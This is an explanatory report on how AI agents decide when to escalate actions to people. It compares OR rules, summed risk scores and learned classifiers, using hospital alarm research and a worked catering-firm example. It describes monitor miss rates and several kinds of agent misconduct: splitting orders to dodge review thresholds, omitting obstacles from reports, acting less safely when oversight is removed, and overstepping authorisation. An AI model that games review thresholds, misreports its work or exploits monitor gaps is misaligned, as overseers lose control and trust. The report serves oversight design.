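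*RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every tool call (a request by the agent to use an outside program) and keeps a separate running total for each quantity it limits. This catches an agent that does too much of something in small steps. The monitor blocks a call that breaks an explicit rule. If a call would exceed a behavioural threshold, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent, not a person, to reconsider. Each hold multiplies the threshold by 1.5, so after five holds it is 7.6 times the original. In New South Wales, by comparison, a specialist has to confirm any change to a patient's calling criteria.

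### Adding up the risk

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, use a sum. Their system manages work orders for companies with several brands and shops. Each of its 85 tools has a base risk level of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical), and the circumstances of each call raise or lower it:

final level = base level + sum of adjustments, kept between 0 and 3.

| Circumstance | Adjustment |
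|---|---|
| more than 10 records affected | +1 |
| another brand affected | +1 |
| published content overwritten | +1 |
| batch of more than 5 items | +1 |
| no way to undo the action | +1 |
| exactly one record affected | −1 |
| agent's own shop only | −1 |

A final level of 2 or more requires a person's approval. The system also blocks any action that crosses from one customer's data into another's, whatever the total.

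Creating 50 repair tickets with a low-risk tool scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent has to ask a person. Both points come from the size of the job, so it is counted twice, just as early warning scores can double count overlapping vital signs. If all the tickets are for the agent's own shop, the total drops to 1 and the agent goes ahead without asking.

The negative adjustments make this sum more compensatory than NEWS, which never subtracts points. An irreversible action with a high-risk tool on one record in the agent's own shop scores 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1. The agent can take this action without approval unless the tool has a separate flag that always requires approval, whereas Roitman's rule would make the agent ask.

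Pan and Hou tested their system in production for four weeks. It handled 1,247 calls that changed data and escalated 23 of them (1.8%) needlessly. That share is small partly because it is a percentage of all calls, including those that were never escalated. If their average escalation rate of 18.3% applies to the same calls, there were about 228 escalations, and one in ten was needless. That is still far better than on hospital wards, where typically nine in ten alarms are false. But Pan and Hou don't count the harmful actions that ran without approval, so the rule's sensitivity is unknown. They also compared their whole interface with a conventional one on 50 tasks. The agent needed human help on 3 tasks with their interface and 11 with the conventional one, but the interfaces differed in too many other ways for this to test the sum.

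*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) gives a weighted version:

*R* = *w*ₜ × tool risk + *w*ₐ × argument risk + *w*꜀ × context risk.

The arguments are the details of the call, such as which file to delete. The agent needs approval when *R* reaches a threshold, and fixed rules deny some commands outright.

*STARS* (2026) tests a score of this kind for an agent's "skills", packaged abilities it can call on. One setting weights the skill's fixed risk at 0.55 and the risk of the particular request at 0.45, then escalates at a total of 0.60 and blocks at 0.75. If both risks run from 0 to 1, neither can trigger an escalation alone, just as no single vital sign can bring a NEWS total to 5.

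The choice of settings had a large effect. Agents completed 94% of validation tasks with no false blocks under these settings, compared with 72% and a false-block rate of 20% under another set. Removing any one of the signals about the request made only a modest difference, probably because the signals overlap.

### A score inside fixed limits

Several designs use both methods and give the fixed rules priority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a risk score must not replace fixed permission checks. In their scheme the score only decides whether an action needs extra approval:

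- if any fixed check fails, refuse
- if all pass and the score is high, ask a person
- if all pass and the score is low, go ahead

This is a recommendation from a review of 89 sources, and Surapani and colleagues did not test it.

*AIRGuard* (2026) also uses a risk label that can tighten the response but can never permit an action that the policy doesn't cover. Unlike in Pan and Hou's sum, a reassuring factor can never cancel a prohibition. The system labels a sensitive action as low-risk, ambiguous or high-risk. It allows a low-risk action that the task or policy covers, may ask the user about an ambiguous one, and isolates or blocks a high-risk one.

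*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-step order: deny actions on the forbidden list, allow those on the safe list, and send everything else to a person. Designers sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Unlisted actions go to a person, whereas a MET list produces no call for a patient who meets none of its criteria. The workload therefore depends on how complete the safe list is.

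Some actions are harmless separately but dangerous together. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers of agent products, describes one developer's agent that could read a confidential sales database and search Google, but was never supposed to use the two together. This is an AND rule, which a list of dangerous single actions can't express. Only 7 of the 35 developers had users confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions, while 14 automatically checked whether the agent had completed its task correctly.

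### The one direct comparison

Only one published study appears to have compared an OR rule with a summed score for agents. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) wrote 174 file changes that a coding agent might propose. Half were harmless, and the rest broke a rule, for instance by writing outside the permitted folders, exposing a password or disabling a test. Both the OR rule and the summed score used the same three yes-or-no detectors. The score's weights (0.45, 0.30 and 0.25) and threshold (0.60) came from an example in a software vendor's documentation.

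| Rule | Allowed, of 63 that it should block | Allowed, of 24 that need a reviewer | Refused, of 87 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one detector | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum, vendor's example | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Sum, best settings found afterwards | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The vendor's weighted sum fails because its largest weight is below the threshold, so one violation is never enough to trigger a refusal. It stopped seven cases, each of which set off two detectors. The best settings put the threshold at 0.05, so any single detector triggers a refusal.

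Zabolotnii proves that if each detector has some case in which it alone fires, the OR rule and the weighted-sum rule agree on all cases exactly when the sum's threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With a threshold that low, any one detector is enough to trigger the sum rule. If the threshold is higher than some detector's weight, a case that sets off only that detector triggers the OR rule but not the sum rule.

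The study was bound to favour the OR rule, because every harmful case broke a rule that Zabolotnii had decided should be enough by itself. These cases all resemble patient B. They don't include anyone like patient A, with several mild worries and no violation, and detectors that return only yes or no can't represent such a case. The study shows that a badly set sum can be dangerous when one factor should decide, but it doesn't test whether a sum is better when no single factor should.

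Its second experiment tells us more about real systems. A model from another company wrote 124 new cases from the policy and a description of the three checks, without seeing the detectors. The OR rule and the best sum each allowed the same 35 of 79 harmful changes, and the vendor's sum allowed 78. Excluding cases outside the detectors' remit and faults in the test, the OR rule missed 16 of 62. A hospital score similarly misses a broken bone that changes no vital sign. Zabolotnii had improved the detectors after the first run on the original cases, in which the OR rule allowed 7 of the 24 that needed a reviewer, so the zeros in the table overstate how well the detectors perform.

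### What the leading coding agents ask about

OpenAI and Anthropic both document when their coding agents need permission, and both now let another AI model answer most of the requests. OpenAI's agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an area with limited access to files and the network. Codex has three main approval settings, according to OpenAI. It can ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never ask. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that count as crossing the boundary:

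- running a command with more access than the sandbox gives
- using a network connection that the sandbox or policy blocks
- editing files outside the permitted folders
- calling an outside tool that requires approval
- visiting a new website in the browser

Any one is enough, so the first stage is an OR rule. In Auto-review mode, a separate AI reviewer then weighs the user's intentions, the setting, the security policy and the likely effects. According to OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex, the reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user has given enough authorisation. If it refuses, Codex must find a safer method or ask the user. The attempt ends after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The yellow zone in New South Wales has a similar two-stage process.

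Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Of 10,000 actions |
|---|---|
| stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| reviewed and approved | 713 |
| refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have sent a person 720 requests instead of 3. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, but Trębacz and colleagues say it offers no guarantee.

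Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a similar "auto mode". *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review and reverse the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. It compares each action with more than twenty rules, which cover mass deletion, sending internal data outside and disabling logs, among other things. It then considers exceptions, and then what the user authorised. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to turn to a person. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026.

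The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from real use at Anthropic and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, does not clearly authorise overwriting its history. Apparent consent cancelled out a serious risk, which is the weakness of a compensatory rule. Anthropic has since added hard denies, which the classifier is meant never to approve. They cover sending code or secrets outside, and organisations can add their own.

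Agents also ask questions that no permission rule requires. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before a consequential decision. Anthropic considers it hard to train a model to recognise which gaps it can fill itself and which only the user can settle. According to a summary of Anthropic's usage research posted by CFA UK, Claude Code stops for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, though experienced users also interrupt more often.

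### Whether people read the request

Escalation helps only if the person who answers can tell a good action from a bad one. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all the requests may be safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that they think more carefully about a whole plan than about each of many small requests.

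Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a mode that lets its agent run for longer. The gap is still very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with alarm fatigue.

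Reviewers were more careful in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve actions one at a time allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%). Among the first 94 participants, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual prompts did (95% interval 10 to 40).

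*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests what the request should contain:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary prompt | 55% | 92% |
| chronological log with full facts | 33% | 88% |
| same facts, organised by consequence | 24% | 86% |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half the requests in this comparison were unsafe, which may have kept people alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to real use.

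The chance of a mistake at which asking becomes worthwhile also rises when reviewers miss mistakes. Suppose a mistake costs four times as much as a review. With a perfect reviewer, an agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 25%. That threshold rises to 33% if the reviewer catches 76% of mistakes, as with the best display in the table, and to 56% if the reviewer catches 45%, as with the ordinary prompt. A reviewer who catches 13.6% is never worth asking at that cost ratio, because the expected saving is always less than the cost of the review. If a mistake costs 100 times as much as a review, asking that same reviewer is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake is above about 7%.

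### How models set their own threshold

A designer can also leave the decision to the model. *Act or Escalate?*, by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, measured what models do when nobody has set a threshold, and compared it with the ideal threshold of 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a mistake).

The main tests used records of real human decisions in four areas: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. In each case the model made a prediction, then decided whether to act on it or pass it to a person. Most runs included a hint that gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case, such as 91%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this figure to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

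They tested eight models from four families. The last column below is calculated from the thresholds. It shows how many times worse a mistake would have to be than a review for the model's threshold to be ideal.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
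| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

At a cost ratio of 4, where the ideal threshold is 75%, two models escalated too rarely and six too often. A threshold over 100% is extrapolated from a fitted line and means the model would escalate more than half the time even if the hint indicated perfect accuracy. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. For example, the thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same company, are 38 percentage points apart.

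These departures are not exactly errors, since the prompt in these runs didn't say how bad a mistake or a review would be. GPT-5-nano's threshold would be about right for a user who considers a mistake 11 times as bad as a review. But the user doesn't know which ratio the model is implicitly using, and that ratio changes when the company swaps one model for another.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, measured how often each model escalated, and worked out what accuracy would have produced the same rate. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's overall estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some comments. A confidence item in an OR rule would trigger far too many escalations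 for those loan applications and too few for those comments.

In the next experiment, two models were told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, given more room to reason, or both. The figures are the share of decisions that matched the ideal.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
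| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen because the model made better predictions but also escalated less. When the prompt also stated the costs, Qwen could use its reasoning to compare them.

Training worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and escalating if the result was above 1. The trained model made the ideal choice almost every time, including on the film data, which it hadn't trained on. But this result depended on the hint, which supplied the accuracy. Without it, the model usually made up an accuracy of between 75% and 85% and did correct arithmetic on it. At a cost ratio of 4, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were then right.

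All eight models are now well behind the best ones, so the thresholds are out of date. The tasks were also simple yes-or-no predictions with known, fixed costs. More importantly for the choice between a list and a score, each decision depended on a single probability, so the experiments show how models apply a threshold but not how well they combine irreversibility, cost, doubt and authority into one judgement.

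### When the agent leaves something out

Any rule that relies on the agent's own account can also fail because that account is incomplete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex reduced the omissions substantially. If an escalation rule includes the item "the agent has hit an obstacle" and the agent doesn't mention the obstacle, a list won't trigger on that item and a score will add nothing for it. The hospital in Taichung had the same problem when its software scored an unassessed patient as alert.

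Some systems avoid relying on what the agent writes. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Adding these made the classifier worse at detecting overstepping. OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. Both systems can detect that an agent is about to delete something, but not an obstacle that leaves no trace in the record.

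Confidence is harder to observe from outside, but a system can partly replace it with a track record. Pan and Hou calculate the confidence of each tool as

0.3 × the author's estimate + 0.7 × the success rate over the last 100 uses.

Tools with a confidence score above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 48% for those below 0.6. This difference is useful, but the scores were checked against human judgement on only 20 tasks. A tool's past results also can't be used to tell whether the current request is unusual.

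A designer has to decide how an agent should treat a missing input. In Zabolotnii's scheme, a mandatory check with an unknown result counts as failed, so the agent can't act until it is resolved. If no qualified reviewer is available in time, the agent waits or stops, and silence never counts as approval. This prevents the agent from treating a missing result as normal, but a broken detector can halt harmless work, and Zabolotnii notes that the delay can itself cause harm.

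## Applying the clinical evidence to an agent's escalation rule

A small firm could quickly copy either hospital design, but only part of the evidence behind them applies to software. Suppose a catering firm has an AI agent that places orders, pays invoices and cancels contracts. The owner wants the agent to ask before it does anything that could go badly wrong, but doesn't want to answer questions all day.

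### Three actions under three rules

Before each action, the firm's software scores five factors from 0 to 3.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed | under $100 | $100–399 | $400–1,599 | $1,600 or more |
| Difficulty of undoing | free to cancel | small fee or some effort | most of the cost is lost | irreversible |
| Outsiders affected | regular supplier only | one new supplier or one customer | several customers | many customers or the public |
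| Distance from instructions | owner asked for it | close substitute | agent's own idea, within its job | no instruction covers it |
| Uncertainty | every detail confirmed | minor detail unconfirmed | important detail unconfirmed | agent is guessing |

Under an OR rule, the agent escalates if any factor scores 3. Under a sum rule, it escalates if the total is 4 or more. A combined rule uses the same total and adds a hard trigger, so the agent also escalates whenever the action is irreversible, whatever the other scores are.

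The agent has three jobs today. The usual coffee is out of stock, so the agent plans to order $250 of another brand from the same supplier. Returning the coffee would cost a small fee, and the agent hasn't confirmed that the beans suit the firm's machine. The owner has told it to cancel a $20-a-month service that stores old invoices, and the provider deletes everything when a customer leaves. Finally, it has to place the weekly $120 order for paper cups.

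| | Coffee | Cancellation | Paper cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty of undoing | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Outsiders affected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **1** |
| OR rule | go ahead | ask | go ahead |
| Sum | ask | go ahead | go ahead |
| Combination | ask | ask | go ahead |

The coffee order resembles patient A, with several mild abnormalities, and the cancellation resembles patient B, with one extreme value. If the agent used a summed score, it would delete years of invoices without telling the owner, because the owner asked for the cancellation and nothing else about it is unusual.

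### A log of 1,000 actions

Every number in the next table is invented. An action is harmful if it would cause the firm some loss and the owner would have stopped or changed it.

| Kind of action | Actions | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, total of 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Irreversible, total of 4 or more | 2 | 1 |
| A 3 on another factor, total of 3 | 40 | 1 |
| A 3 on another factor, total of 4 or more | 22 | 4 |
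| No 3, total of 4 or more | 50 | 7 |
| No 3, total of 1 to 3 | 380 | 4 |
| Total of 0 | 500 | 1 |
| All actions | 1,000 | 20 |

The 0.8% share of irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Nearly half of those calls were for software engineering, and an AI model judged which ones looked irreversible, so the share for a purchasing agent could be quite different.

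If the owner spots every harmful action on review, the rules perform as follows:

| Rule | Reviews | Harmful actions caught | Missed | Reviews per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: any 3 | 70 | 8 | 12 | 8.8 |
| Sum: total of 4 or more | 74 | 12 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Combination: total of 4 or more, or irreversible | 80 | 14 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Total of 4 or more, or any 3 | 120 | 15 | 5 | 8.0 |

The sum catches 50% more than the OR rule for about the same number of reviews. Adding the hard trigger results in six more reviews and two more catches. Extending that trigger to a score of 3 on any factor adds another 40 reviews but only one catch, because the owner expects most of those actions, such as a large monthly order.

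These results follow from the numbers in the log, which are based on the assumptions that the firm's actions behave roughly like ward patients and that irreversible actions are unusually dangerous. With other numbers, the OR rule could perform best. The table shows only what a firm would need to count to find out which rule is best.

### Moving one hard trigger

Suppose the owner also wants the agent to ask whenever an action scores 2 for difficulty of undoing, meaning that most of the cost would be lost. In the log, this rule adds 60 reviews, raising the total by 75%, from 80 to 140, and catches one more harmful action. The blood pressure limit in Q-ADDS had a similar effect on workload.

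The owner has other ways to catch more:

| Change to the combination | Extra reviews | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Hard trigger at 2 for difficulty of undoing | 60 | 1 |
| Hard trigger at 3 for every factor | 40 | 1 |
| Total of 3 instead of 4 | 100 | 3 |

If a review takes $5 of the owner's time and a harmful action costs $150 on average, a change has to catch at least one harmful action per 30 reviews to pay for itself. None of the three does. Lowering the total comes close, because it would take $500 of reviewing to prevent $450 of harm. It would be worth doing if a harmful action cost $200 on average.

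Averages are misleading for the irreversible actions, however. If losing the invoices would cost the firm $5,000, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%. The owner should keep that trigger even if the first six such actions turn out fine.

This sum leaves out another drawback of extra reviews, which is that people who get too many requests turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A rule that sends the owner 140 questions may therefore protect the firm less than one that sends 80.

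### What a point should stand for

NEWS points all measure the same thing, the chance of a bad outcome. The purchasing factors mix the chance of a mistake (uncertainty and distance from instructions) with the size of the damage. Adding them looks like a muddle, but it has a justification. Expected loss is a product, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum, as with likelihood ratios:

log(expected loss) = log(chance of a mistake) + log(size of the loss).

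This works only if a point stands for the same multiple in every factor scored. The money bands above start at $100, $400 and $1,600, so each point stands for roughly a fourfold rise in the amount at stake. A point for uncertainty should then stand for a fourfold rise in the chance of a mistake, for example from 1% to 4% to 16% to 64%. A firm that scores uncertainty by feel will probably not get this right, but it can later check its scores against its own mistakes.

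The cancellation scores 3 points, the maximum for a single factor, as a very low blood pressure does under NEWS. Those 3 points can represent at most a 64-fold rise in expected loss, and a thousandfold rise would need 5. The price of the service also understates the loss, because the invoices are worth far more than $20 a month. Low scores on the other factors shouldn't offset the deletion, because they don't make it any less permanent.

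Offsetting is reasonable in the other direction. A $1,500 order of chairs puts little money at risk if the firm can return them free for 30 days, but only if somebody looks at the order within that time.

"Irreversible" also needs a narrow definition. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and an agent that had to ask before every email would be useless. The firm can adapt the limit that Jarvis and colleagues proposed for single vital signs, so that the trigger fires only when the expected loss is at least as high as it is at a total score of 4. The agent could then email a customer about a delivery without asking, but would have to ask before sending a signed two-year contract.

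### When two factors are one worry

The coffee order scores 1 for distance from instructions because it is a substitute. It scores 1 for uncertainty because the agent doesn't know whether the substitute suits the machine. Both points come from the same fact. If the firm counted that fact only once, the total would be 3 and the agent would go ahead.

The right choice depends on whether substitutes with an unconfirmed detail go wrong more often than other substitutes. A hospital with thousands of deaths on record can estimate that by fitting the weights together. The catering firm can't, but it can check whether two factors nearly always rise together in its log. If they do, it can count only the higher of the two, an adjustment that hard triggers don't need.

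### Small steps that add up

If an agent places thirty orders of $90, each order scores 0 for money, even though together they commit $2,700. This happens because each score covers only what that order adds. On a ward, a pulse that rises by two beats an hour will eventually register as high, because each reading measures the patient's present state.

*AgentTrust* (2026) notes that most production guardrails judge each call separately. Surapani and colleagues reviewed authorization methods and found none that limits an agent's total use of information based on its assigned task. An agent allowed to read calendars, emails and contacts may therefore work out things that no single source would reveal.

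For money, the firm can easily fix this by scoring the running total for each supplier and each purpose over the past month. The eighteenth $90 order would then score 3, because it brings the total to $1,620.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version, in which all the steps of a task draw on one risk budget, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes and estimates how bad each would be. It then averages the worst ones, giving the most weight to the very worst, and compares the result with what remains of the budget.

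They use the worst outcomes because an ordinary average can obscure a rare, large loss. Suppose an order has a 1% chance of costing the firm $5,000 and otherwise costs nothing extra. The average cost is $50, well within a remaining budget of $600, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is $1,000, which exceeds that budget.

With Llama3-70B, attacks planted in material that the agent read succeeded 14% of the time under this system, compared with 34.5% under the best alternative and 45.5% with no defence. With Qwen2-72B, the system beat the best alternative by only half a percentage point. These tests covered attacks rather than honest overspending, and they don't isolate the effect of the shared budget.

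### An agent chooses its own readings

Unlike a patient, who can't choose to have a systolic pressure of 91 to avoid a call, an agent can avoid review by placing a $399 order or splitting a $900 order into ten. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone. If a company rewards an agent in training for finishing tasks quickly, and reviews slow it down, the training will favour whatever habits avoid reviews.

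People do this on a large scale. In *Discretion at the Margin*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) studied public purchasing in Colombia, where buyers can use quicker and less competitive procedures below certain values. They found 49,631 more purchases just under the small-purchase limit than a smooth distribution would produce. These extra purchases made up 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the limit. The limits move every January with the minimum wage, and the excess moved with them, so a preference for round numbers alone doesn't explain it.

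Fewer purchases cluster below the higher limit, above which an open tender is the default, but their outcomes are informative:

| | Clustered just below the tender limit | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders | 3.52 | 6.97 |
| Discount obtained | 4.6% | 8.7% |

Of the purchases clustered below this limit, 46.2% ended up above it. Colombian law lets buyers enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it. The catering firm should therefore rescore an order whenever the agent adds to it.

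There is less evidence that agents behave this way. Training can change how often a model asks. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained with rewards for useful questions about software tasks asked 3.0 questions on average, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The coding agent then solved 36.8% of the tasks, compared with 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% when it had complete instructions from the start. Asking less was an improvement in this case, but a company that rewarded fewer interruptions without also rewarding good results could teach its agent to keep quiet when it should ask.

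The firm can look for the problem as the Colombian study did. If the log has 30 orders between $360 and $399 and only 4 between $400 and $439, something is probably wrong. Lowering the limit to $350 for a month would show whether the cluster moves with it. Surapani and colleagues argue more broadly, from research on reward hacking, in which a system meets its measured target while defeating the purpose behind it, that the check on an agent's authority should sit outside the model the company is training.

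### Correct sums from wrong scores

Software removes the arithmetic errors that nurses make, but the total is still wrong if the scores being added are wrong. The firm's system can read the price and the supplier from the order, but it takes judgement to decide whether an action is reversible or how far it departs from what the owner meant.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when such factors change. They took records of agents at work, cut each record off at a risky moment and asked a model what it would do next. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time, such as how many people the action would affect or whether anyone could reverse it. The 20 models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

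The leading models in the study acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when the agent could do what the user asked safely, and in 27–40% when no safe way existed. Across models, scenarios that changed oversight or scale had the highest rates of unsafe action, at 60% and 57%. Removing the chance for someone to review the action led models to act unsafely in 45 of 86 cases (52%) that they had previously handled safely. In one scenario, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data to an outsider went ahead once the user had approved it in advance and become unavailable.

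The exact rates are uncertain because AI judges did the grading and agreed with human graders on only 79% of the safety labels they checked. The pattern should still concern the catering firm, because an agent may be least careful when the owner is on holiday, which is when a mistake will go unnoticed longest.

Agents can also be wrong about what they are acting on. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. An agent that made the same mistake with a supplier's contract might well have scored its own uncertainty as 0.

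So the firm should take as many scores as it can from records that the agent doesn't write. For instance, it can get refund terms from the supplier's contract and keep its own list of services that delete data on cancellation. If a score is missing, it is safest to count it as 3 until someone finds the actual value. AgentTrust similarly requests a review whenever its AI judge is unavailable.

### The case for an OR rule

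The owner can write an OR rule on the first day, without any data, and each question has an obvious reason ("this can't be undone"). The rule still works when some scores are missing, and no number of reassuring details can cancel a serious one. The hospital evidence against lists comes from general wards, where most patients in danger have several abnormal signs. Nobody has shown that most dangerous purchases have several faults. If most have one glaring fault, the OR rule's weakness hardly matters.

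If the owner lowered every limit from 3 to 2 to catch more harmful actions, the rule would flag 220 actions in the invented log and catch 15 harmful ones, which is nearly 15 reviews per catch. The coffee order would still go through, because none of its scores is above 1. The hospitals that widened their lists of calling criteria had the same problem.

### The case for a sum

A sum flags the coffee order, and the owner can adjust the workload by changing one number. It also ranks the actions, so an owner with little time can review the most worrying ones first. Dawes's results suggest that rough weights are good enough, provided that every factor matters somewhat and higher scores indicate greater concern.

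But Dawes's examples and the ward studies count each bad outcome equally, one death the same as another, whereas one bad purchase can cost a hundred times as much as another. A summed score that catches most mistakes can still miss the only one that would have closed the firm. The firm could fix this within the score by giving irreversible actions 4 points instead of 3. That produces exactly the same decisions as combining the score with a separate hard trigger, but the separate trigger is easier to explain and harder to weaken by accident when somebody adjusts the weights.

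### The case for a learned risk model

A learned model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to score. eCART outperformed NEWS on the wards, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. A learned model can also follow a whole sequence of actions. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes one that keeps a running summary of everything the agent has done and predicts the effect of the agent's next step. It then allows, holds or blocks that step, and accumulated risk is one reason to hold it.

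A learned model still needs a threshold, and moving it trades missed problems against false alarms. Anthropic's classifier runs a quick filter on each action, then a slower check on whatever the filter flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the slower check reduces the number wrongly blocked from 850 to 40, but it more than doubles the share of oversteps that get through. That may suit a programmer whose mistakes are mostly recoverable, while a firm handling payments might prefer the quick filter because it lets fewer oversteps through.

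The evidence from real use is also weaker than it looks. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Looking only at flagged sessions has the same flaw as studying only patients for whom someone called the emergency team. The comparison also wasn't randomized, because users chose which mode to work in. An outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did when requests left the target or the risk unclear.

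The catering firm couldn't train such a model because it has far fewer past cases than eCART was trained on. A company that supplies agents to thousands of firms might collect enough data, and its customers could then use its model in place of the sum. They should still keep their own hard triggers separate from the model. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even when the classifier is on.

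### Setting and rechecking the threshold

At 20 actions a day, the firm needs 50 working days to collect a log of 1,000. If that log resembles the invented one, it will contain 20 harmful actions, about a thousandth of the number of bad-outcome observations in the Portsmouth data. Catching 14 of the 20, as the combination did, would be consistent with a true sensitivity from about 48% to 85%, and the combination's lead over the sum is only two actions. Collecting 200 harmful actions would take about two years, and the firm will probably have changed models by then.

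The owner should therefore start from judgement and the likely consequences of mistakes, and use the log to correct large errors. For the first few weeks, the agent could ask about every action while the software records the scores. The owner would note which actions needed changing and how serious the consequences would have been otherwise. Those notes give a first estimate of how risky each total score is and how serious mistakes are, which is enough to set a threshold.

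Once the rule is running, the log is misleading in two ways. A bad order that the owner stops leaves no harm on record, so the firm has to count it as a catch. Nobody looks at the actions that didn't trigger a review, so the firm notices misses only if they cause an obvious problem. The firm has to sample those actions and check them afterwards, ideally using a reviewer who doesn't know which actions triggered a review.

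A plain random sample is a poor way to find rare mistakes. Under the combination, 920 of the 1,000 actions go ahead without review, and six of them are harmful. A random check of 100 of the 920 has about an even chance of finding none of the six. If it found none, the firm could conclude only that no more than about 25 of the 920 were harmful.

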